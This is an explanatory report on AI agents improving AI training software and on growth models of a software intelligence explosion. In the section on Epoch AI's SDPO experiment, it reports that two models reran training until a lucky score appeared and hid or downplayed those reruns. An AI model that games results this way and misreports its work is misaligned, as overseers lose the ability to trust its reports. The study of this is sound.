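The best-known method to come out of the contest is Muon, an optimiser that adjusts whole matrices of parameters together, which emerged from work on the speedrun in October 2024. According to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, it cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26-fold gain. METR notes that the developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. Yet in the largest models that Wen, Hall and colleagues tested, its advantage over well-tuned AdamW was only about 10 percent. A method can therefore work almost anywhere but bring a smaller gain in most settings than it did in the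 contest.

With help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, METR also sorted the 77 records by where their main ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7 |
| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0 |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 |

The three factors multiply to about 31, the measured total speed-up. In a second classification, by depth, shallow and moderate changes account for a 21-fold speed-up, which leaves about 1.5-fold for deeper ideas. In one of the simpler changes, a contestant made training about 30 percent faster mainly by switching to a newly released library.

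So most of the speed-up came from bringing a basic program up to date, which helps explain why the contest moved so fast. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but METR cites two analyses of progress since the original GPT-2 that both put the gain in FLOP efficiency at only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. The contest's figure also includes gains from better use of the chips, which a count of FLOP leaves out. Its yearly rate is a poor guide to progress at a company whose program is already up to date.

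However, there were still ideas to add after the program caught up. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Old ideas also kept producing gains. According to TMTPost's *彩云科技* (2026), the two largest gains between March and September 2026, of 3.1 and 3.7 percent, came from the Chinese company Caiyun, which based them on designs it had presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and 2025.

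As record times fall, the contest also becomes less like the training runs that matter most. Eight H100 chips can perform at most about 10^17 operations in 6.7 seconds, roughly one five-billionth of what the largest training runs use. At that scale, methods whose value grows with compute have little chance to help, while lookup tables and savings of a few tenths of a second can decide a record.

### Agents' records compared with people's

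By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a human contributor. All four agents were systems that companies had built specially for machine-learning research. Matching METR's descriptions to Brunborg's list gives the size of each gain:

| Agent | Main change | Cut in time |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Better coordination between chips and better connections between layers | 1.2% |
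| Locus | Merging several steps of the loss calculation | 0.9% |
| Aster | More efficient memory access | 0.5% |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate and shorter passages early in training | 1.3% |

Together these changes cut the time by just under 4 percent. METR classed all of them as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. But a random sample of recent human records would have looked much the same, so we can't conclude from four cases that agents have shallower ideas than people. The teams also didn't disclose how much computation the agents used, and it isn't known how closely people directed them.

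Station also found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Agents may be well suited to this kind of patient checking, which can keep producing gains after the obvious ideas are used up.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy gave an agent the whole job of improving nanochat, his small project for training a model to GPT-2's level. His system, autoresearch, repeats a simple loop:

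1. The agent edits the training program.
2. The program trains a small model for five minutes.
3. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards it.
4. The agent reads the history of earlier experiments and picks something new to try.

*How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements. Combined, they cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

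That is a 1.12-fold gain in speed. Spread evenly over 20 changes, it comes to about 0.6 percent each, and over 700 experiments, about 0.016 percent each. At the same rate, doubling the training speed would take about 4,200 experiments, or 12 days. But this estimate assumes the agent would keep finding improvements as easily as in the first two days. Most of the improvements it found were repairs or better settings, and a program has a limited number of oversights to fix. For instance, the agent found that a missing scale factor was spreading the model's attention too thinly and that one group of parameters had no protection against overfitting.

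The agent kept any change that improved the score in a short run, so some of the 20 changes may have passed by luck. The 1.12-fold gain is more trustworthy because it was measured on the combined system. The figures don't include a separate gain for each change, so they can't show whether the gains multiplied in full.

The rules of the loop also let the agent edit only the training program, not the data, which was the most valuable part of the system. According to the leaderboard in the *nanochat* repository, switching to a different dataset a few days earlier had cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Matching that reduction would take about 54 changes of 0.6 percent each.

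An agent can gain more in fewer attempts when it starts from a system that people have tuned less. Tobi Lütke, who heads Shopify, used the same kind of loop on a model that rewrites search queries. After 37 experiments overnight, a model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 19 percent higher than his earlier one with 1.6 billion. Neither his run nor Karpathy's was a controlled study.

All of the agent's improvements to nanochat carried over from a model with 12 layers to one with 24. Nanochat adjusts the rest of the model to its depth, so the larger model needs roughly 60 times as much compute if width grows in proportion to depth and the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to search for improvements with small experiments. But training a model at GPT-2's level in nanochat still takes only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, around ten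 million times less than the largest training runs. The OpenRSI Index, a benchmark project in its preview stage, may provide a more demanding test. In one of its tasks, agents try to improve the training of models with 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters, with more than 18,000 chip-hours allowed for each run.

### Ten thousand experiments on one optimiser

Another track of the speedrun fixes the model and the data, and lets contestants change only the optimiser, the initial parameters and a few settings. It counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, ran about 10,000 experiments on this track in two weeks. Claude Code's best result was 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry.

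The agents reached their results mostly by combining methods that people had already published. In one round, Prime Intellect told them to pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check. The agents wrote many proposals, but none improved on the baseline. In the other rounds they relied on new entries that people kept submitting, and Claude Code found one of its most useful components only because a restart made it look at the latest submissions.

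The agents also added parts much more readily than they removed them. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove components from its best system one at a time and readjust some settings, the system needed about 20 fewer steps, because some of the components had been making it worse. Those 20 steps are a third of the final lead over the human entry. An agent that only adds parts will therefore tend to produce a system that is slower and more complicated than necessary.

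Poor tuning also made the agents reject good ideas. They didn't always readjust basic settings such as the learning rate before trying a new optimiser. Prime Intellect gives SOAP, a matrix-based optimiser, as an example of an idea the agents may have dropped too early. Both agents' best final systems used a version of SOAP for part of the model.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 AI models on the same track. The baseline was 3,290 steps, and by then the human record had fallen to 2,600. These are five of the results:

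| Model | Best after 24 hours | Best overall | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 811 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 292 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 713 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 963 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 185 |

Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between the baseline and the human record. It saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over roughly the next week, so its progress slowed quickly but did not stop. Its average gain was about 0.02 percent per experiment, close to the average for autoresearch. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments but saved fewer than half as many steps, which suggests that choosing good experiments matters at least as much as running many.

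### Building on designs that aren't the best

An agent that always continues from the best version so far searches much as agents do in the NK model, and it can get stuck for the same reason. Autoresearch reduces this problem by letting the agent read about its failed attempts, but each new experiment still starts from the current best program.

Other systems keep an archive of many earlier versions, including some that are worse than the current best, and sometimes build on those. One is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to rewrite programs and scores the results automatically. Another is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code.

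In the three-part NK example, a search stuck at 111 could escape if its archive still contained 110. 110 has a lower value than 111 (0.63 against 0.70), but changing one part of it produces 100, the best design.

Keeping an archive uses many experiments on designs that never lead to better ones, and the archived designs have to differ in useful ways. Eighty versions that differ only in their learning rates would give the search few new directions. An archive helps the search recombine and revise ideas the language model can generate, but it doesn't supply missing components, so it helps more with local optima than with a shortage of ideas.

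### From small changes to a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI can invent a method. The experiment was based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique recently discovered by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two AI models that had never seen the SDPO paper each got 3,000 chip-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their gains with SDPO's.

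On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning included the fact that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them. The speedrun's rules on statistical significance catch most lucky results, but in open-ended research a person has to check for them, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

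Two newer models fell short of the original result even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several experiments went badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a similar split between engineering and research. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the work. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

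The experiments cover only three research problems and a few models, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. The agents' weakness at invention also matters more for some kinds of progress than for others. In the speedrun up to March 2026, shallow and moderate changes produced most of the gain, and agents can already find many changes like these. But most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed came from two big changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between parameters and data. An agent that could only combine small improvements would have made LSTMs slightly faster without arriving at the Transformer.

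## Growth models: does each improvement make the next one easier?

An AI agent that improves AI software may later run on that software. If the improvements make it smarter or cheaper to run, it should find the next ones sooner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts the extreme case, which I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. But each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas, so progress accelerates only if the feedback is strong enough to make up for that.

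### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes several ways steady effort can lead to sudden jumps.

In a cascade, one advance makes a different one possible. Yudkowsky suggested that farming led to regular trade, trade to debt records, and debt records to writing. In a cycle, a process's output causes more of the same process. His example was the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, in which each splitting uranium atom released neutrons that could split others. If each fission causes 0.9994 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. An insight is a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes many problems easier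 to solve.

Yudkowsky's case rests mainly on recursion, in which an AI redesigns its own thinking. Evolution didn't speed up while it was producing human brains, and today's scientists have much the same brains as Newton had. A self-improving AI, by contrast, would keep getting better at finding improvements. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide, because they come from evolution and human scientists, whose basic abilities stayed the same.

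Hanson thought that most progress comes from many small innovations by different people, which spread through trade and copying. To pull far ahead of the world, a single project would have to replace all of that with its own discoveries. People have used tools to make better tools for centuries, and no team has pulled far ahead of the others. One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory tried to build tools that would make it better at building tools. The laboratory produced famous inventions but didn't outgrow the rest of the computer industry.

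Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together improve it by a factor of about a million, and he thought Yudkowsky's scenario needed far more than that. He saw no sign of such a dense series of insights in AI research. He did expect machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but across the whole economy.

In most months since then, progress has looked more like Hanson's picture, with many small gains from many people. Yet a few changes, such as the Transformer, were worth dozens of ordinary ones. Neither pattern is strong evidence about recursion, because until recently people did nearly all of the research.

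Yudkowsky admitted that software differs from uranium, since nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. But he suggested asking what an AI's average multiplication factor would be. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had no model of AI comparable to Fermi's physical model, which gave precise predictions. Economists have since tried to build one.

### When progress speeds up

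The main quantity in growth models is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the design-complexity model, where cost falls as attempts accumulate, r is 1/(γd), or about a third for a typical industrial technology.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. The next doubling then comes sooner only if it takes less than twice as much work as the last one.

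If r is 2, one doubling of software takes a 1.41-fold increase in cumulative effort. A field that has done 100 units of research needs 41 more for the next doubling, then 59, then 83. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the researchers work twice as fast, so it takes only 71 percent as long. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple each time. The field then needs 300 more units, then 1,200, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next few go like this:

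| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.2 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 24 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 48 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 96 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When r is just above 1, growth accelerates mildly. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take 60 months at r = 1, 38 months at r = 1.2 and 20 months at r = 2.

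The usual growth equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, gives the same threshold:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With fixed computing power C, AI supplies labour equal to C × A. Substituting this for L makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

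Taken literally, the equation then implies that A becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this can't happen unless the time for one pass through the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. In the example with r = 2, the seventh doubling would take about three weeks. Progress can't be that fast if training and deploying a new model takes a month. It could still be faster than exponential for a while if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last.

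The model also describes AI labour becoming more efficient rather than AI becoming smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats the model as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on increasing their intelligence.

### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency doubles every year while research inputs double every two years, r is 2.

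*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several published estimates and adds a new one. Eth and Davidson (2025) compared doubling times in several fields with the growth of inputs and got a range of 1 to 4. The other published estimates come from Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
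|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Chess is the only field in the table with a central estimate of r below 1, and its progress is unusually well documented. But even there, whether r is below 1 depends on the speed of the games used to measure it. Stockfish's efficiency grew 1.8-fold a year in fast games and 2.4-fold in slower ones, so an estimate from the slower games would be about 50 percent higher, enough to raise r from 0.83 to above 1.

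For optimisation solvers, r is hard to estimate because the growth in research effort is hard to measure. The work was spread over universities and several companies, and much of it was ordinary programming. Linear programming software became about 12 percent more efficient each year between 2001 and 2020, so r is above 1 only if research effort grew more slowly than that.

The same problem affects AI. Tadepalli uses the number of staff at leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year. With that figure and the same efficiency growth, r would be roughly 4.

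Estimates of efficiency growth disagree even more. Dividing Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate by the growth in laboratory staff gives an r of about 1.2. The same calculation gives 1.6 with Amodei's fourfold guess and 2.7 with Epoch AI's tenfold guess. If we count only the changes that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, r falls to 0.1. Estimates of r therefore vary largely because researchers still disagree about how much AI software has improved.

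### Why efficiency and capability both matter

The simple model treats research labour as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out the absurd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computation produces on those tasks. The model also counts doing the same task better as efficiency, which differs from the everyday meaning.

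If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumptions, AI that can do half of the tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, however cheap it becomes. AI that can do 90 percent of them can raise it at most about 370-fold.

Improving capability without efficiency also fails to produce an explosion, because the same AI workforce is spread across more tasks. If AI supplies twice as much labour as the human staff, total research output can at most triple, even if AI can do nearly every task. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency, and the lower of the two returns sets the long-run pace.

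Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more computing power.

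These figures give capability returns of 3.45, comfortably above the threshold. The efficiency returns are 1.07, so a cut of about 6 percent would bring them down to it. Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (a software intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
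| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli says that the 49 percent figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate is large but based on limited evidence. The step that converts longer time horizons into automated work relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects can take months. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, so the share of real research that AI can do may grow more slowly than estimated.

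The model may understate progress because it always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also counts superhuman judgement about which ideas to pursue only as an efficiency gain. But the model may overstate progress because it leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle to an explosion.

### The compute bottleneck

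A thousand AI researchers still have to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, they may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure as an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is near 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra chips, because research needs the two in fixed proportions. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing chips. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity at 2.58 when they counted all research computing, and about 0 when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. The study therefore supports either side, depending on which experiments researchers need.

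Suppose, as a middle case, that research output depends on computing and labour with weights of two thirds and one third, roughly their shares of research spending. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce then raises research output by only about 26%, or a third of a doubling. The feedback sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research leads to at least one further doubling of research output.

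We can calculate this figure from the growth rates Tadepalli cites for staff and research computing. For the last column, we assume that better software has reduced the compute that experiments need in the same proportion, and will continue to do so.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Doublings returned if experiments cost the same | Doublings returned if experiments get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
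| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli's baseline) | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 0.67 | 0.86 |

All four figures are below 1. Cheaper experiments help, but they must also have helped in the past, so the part of historical progress that came from them can't also count as evidence of higher returns to effort. The calculation is rough, and the weights could change if AI systems became much better at choosing experiments. Still, a forecaster who gets an r above 1 from staff numbers alone may be leaving out the larger input.

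### Two effects of scale dependence

Improvements that help more in large training runs strengthen the bottleneck argument, because researchers may need large experiments to find them. Those experiments won't need less compute over time if they have to keep pace with the size of the biggest models. Josephson used this to argue that a software-only explosion would be harder to achieve than it might seem. The argument is weaker for methods that show promise in small runs, as the first Transformers did.

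The other effect is on the estimate of r itself. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose researchers discover mixture-of-experts models when training runs use 10^22 FLOP, and the method gives only a 1.1-fold gain. Training runs then grow a thousandfold, and the gain rises to fourfold. Using the fourfold gain to estimate r credits software with a benefit that also required a thousand times as much computing. That extra computing wouldn't be available during a software intelligence explosion.

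Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the bias is small in the figures AI companies use internally. In another made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the bias, the company would need to train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

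The correction would lower the logarithmic growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9.

Davidson's reply depends on companies measuring progress every few months. Once a method is part of the reference system, any further benefit it gets from scale no longer counts as new progress. If the company in the example compared its methods every three months and the bias built up evenly, only about a quarter of the bias would remain. That would lower r by about 7 percent, from 1.2 to 1.1.

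This is a good answer for a company that measures progress this way, but Davidson is guessing that companies do. It is a weaker defense of public estimates that compare methods many years apart. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which would show how large the bias is. Even with an unbiased r, we would not know whether researchers could have found the new methods without running larger and larger experiments.

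### Friction and weak feedback

Some sceptics accept that AI speeds up AI research but expect friction to reduce the gains. Lambert (2026), who works on training language models, says in *Lossy self-improvement* that runaway progress needs a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, with each round bringing bigger gains and no new friction. Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research, but with friction keeping progress closer to linear than exponential.

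Lambert's main example is that agents are best at improving one number, such as a test loss. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. Lambert says more than 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training is in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. This fits the experiments in which agents accumulated components that later turned out to slow training.

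He also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each step towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Supporting evidence includes a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900. But patents vary hugely in value, and estimates of r already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The brake is a reason to expect a low r, but it isn't precise enough to determine whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The friction between components is a stronger objection, since past estimates are based on human teams, and large groups of AI agents may duplicate more work than people do.

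Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This corresponds to a multiplication factor of about 0.1 to 0.2 in Fermi's reactor. An initial gain of 10 units would lead to another 1 or 2, then a fraction of a unit, and the total would level off at about 11 to 12.5. AI would be helping to improve itself, as Naam agrees it does, but the gains would not run away.

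Naam, a technology writer, also argues that it has taken exponentially growing resources just to maintain the pace of progress, and that better AI may now be helping to maintain it. This would explain how AI could do a great deal of research without progress visibly accelerating. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his conclusion.

One reply is that the factor may rise above 0.1 or 0.2. In Tadepalli's model, the feedback is weak while people do most of the tasks and gets stronger as AI takes over more of them. Fermi's reactor was also far below the threshold when it had only a few layers, but the physicists could calculate what each layer would add, and nobody can yet do that for AI research. Another reply is that Naam saw no signs of runaway acceleration when he wrote in September 2026, but six weeks later METR published evidence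 that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

### Measured acceleration inside AI companies

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal benchmark results, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

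Different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

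Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public measurement mainly covers tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't refute Lambert's point about messier research.

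Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has four steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both computing and better methods. If computing grows at its usual rate, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
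2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, the boost to labour must be the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.
4. After several months of this, the necessary boost may be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about 12 times, which is close to the tenfold figure. But the tenfold figure depends on the weights assumed for labour and experiments. If labour counted for a third of research and experiments for two thirds, the second step would require a boost of 8 to 27 times. Self-reports are also weak evidence, since people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

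Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, but she calculates that, because of bottlenecks, about ten times as much effective labour would produce only about twice the progress. The pace could double even if r is below 1, because a large, sudden addition of AI labour would speed up research for a while. The pace would then fall back unless that labour kept growing. To distinguish this from a self-sustaining explosion, METR would need to see progress keep accelerating for reasons other than growth in chips and staff.

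Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. Cotra reports that Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

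Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

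Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. AI's contribution may have grown during the autumn, or it may have helped maintain the steady trend all along, as Naam's argument would suggest. The October figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a steady index doesn't show how fast progress would have been without AI.

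## What past algorithmic progress allows us to predict

Most quantitative forecasts of AI treat better methods as extra computing power. The forecaster multiplies an assumed yearly gain in efficiency by the yearly growth in training compute, then converts the resulting effective compute into a level of capability. Suppose some ability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models, and training compute grows fourfold a year. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and models reach the ability in 2.8 years. They would take 4.2 years if methods became only 1.3 times as efficient each year, and 1.9 years if methods became 10 times as efficient.

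### The rates in current models

Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* starts from a gain of about 2.5 times a year, which Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for image recognition. Progress towards more general AI could be faster or slower, so the model multiplies this rate by an adjustment factor from a staff poll. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a gain of about 3.5 times a year for language models. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts recent growth in effective training compute at about tenfold a year, counting hardware and methods together. It estimates that software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over AI research, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

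The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI 2027 scenario, models how fast software improves instead of assuming a fixed rate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calculates the rate from research labour, the computing power available for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then kept only the simulations that agreed with this figure.

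### One history projected three ways

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 can support three very different forecasts:

- **A constant yearly rate.** The total gain of 3,360 times over 11 years works out at 2.1 times a year.
- **A rate with compute held fixed.** For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same years was only about 20 times, or 1.31 times a year.
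- **A rate measured against current methods.** Relative to ordinary dense Transformers, mixture-of-experts models have a constant gain of 2 in the reconstruction, so the yearly gain is zero.

The table extends each rate for five years. Where training compute grows, it grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend that Gundlach and colleagues use.

| Projection | Yearly factor from methods | Methods after five years | Training compute after five years | Effective compute after five years |
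|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 2.1 | 41 | 1,160 | 47,000 |
| Compute held fixed | 1.31 | 3.9 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Against current methods | 1 | 1 | 1,160 | 1,160 |

If compute stopped growing, the constant rate would predict a 41-fold improvement in methods, about ten times as much as the fixed-compute rate would. But the fixed-compute rate comes from tiny training runs, and most of the growth it measures came from the Transformer, so forecasting with it requires assuming that researchers will keep making discoveries of that size. The last row is based on the assumption that they will discover nothing new, so it is more of a lower bound than a forecast.

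The rows also use different units, because the first measures methods against LSTMs and the last against Transformers. If nobody invented anything new for five years but training runs kept growing, Transformers' advantage over LSTMs would still grow by 63 percent a year. Effective compute would therefore rise about 13,300-fold in LSTM terms and 1,160-fold in Transformer terms. Both figures describe the same models, and on Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves both correspond to a fall of about 48 percent in the part of the loss above the floor, because extra compute helps an LSTM less. A forecaster who measured growth against LSTMs but used the Transformer curve to convert it into loss would predict a fall of 59 percent.

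### A smooth total with few large parts

In this reconstruction, most of the gain comes from two changes, but the total can rise smoothly because both became more valuable as training runs steadily grew. The smooth curve is therefore better evidence of steady investment in computing than of a steady supply of inventions. Gundlach and colleagues expect long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

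If big changes arrive at random and average two every 11 years, there is a 40 percent chance of none in the next five years, a 37 percent chance of one and a 23 percent chance of two or more. These probabilities understate the uncertainty, because two past events are too few to estimate the true average reliably.

Still, the reconstruction leaves out reasoning models and other advances in post-training. Extrapolation is also more reliable when many separate changes contribute to progress, as in the chess engine Stockfish. A forecaster who counts improvements in data and post-training as well as architecture can average over more sources of progress.

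### If growth in compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues argue that methods would improve more slowly too. Their argument concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and has four steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
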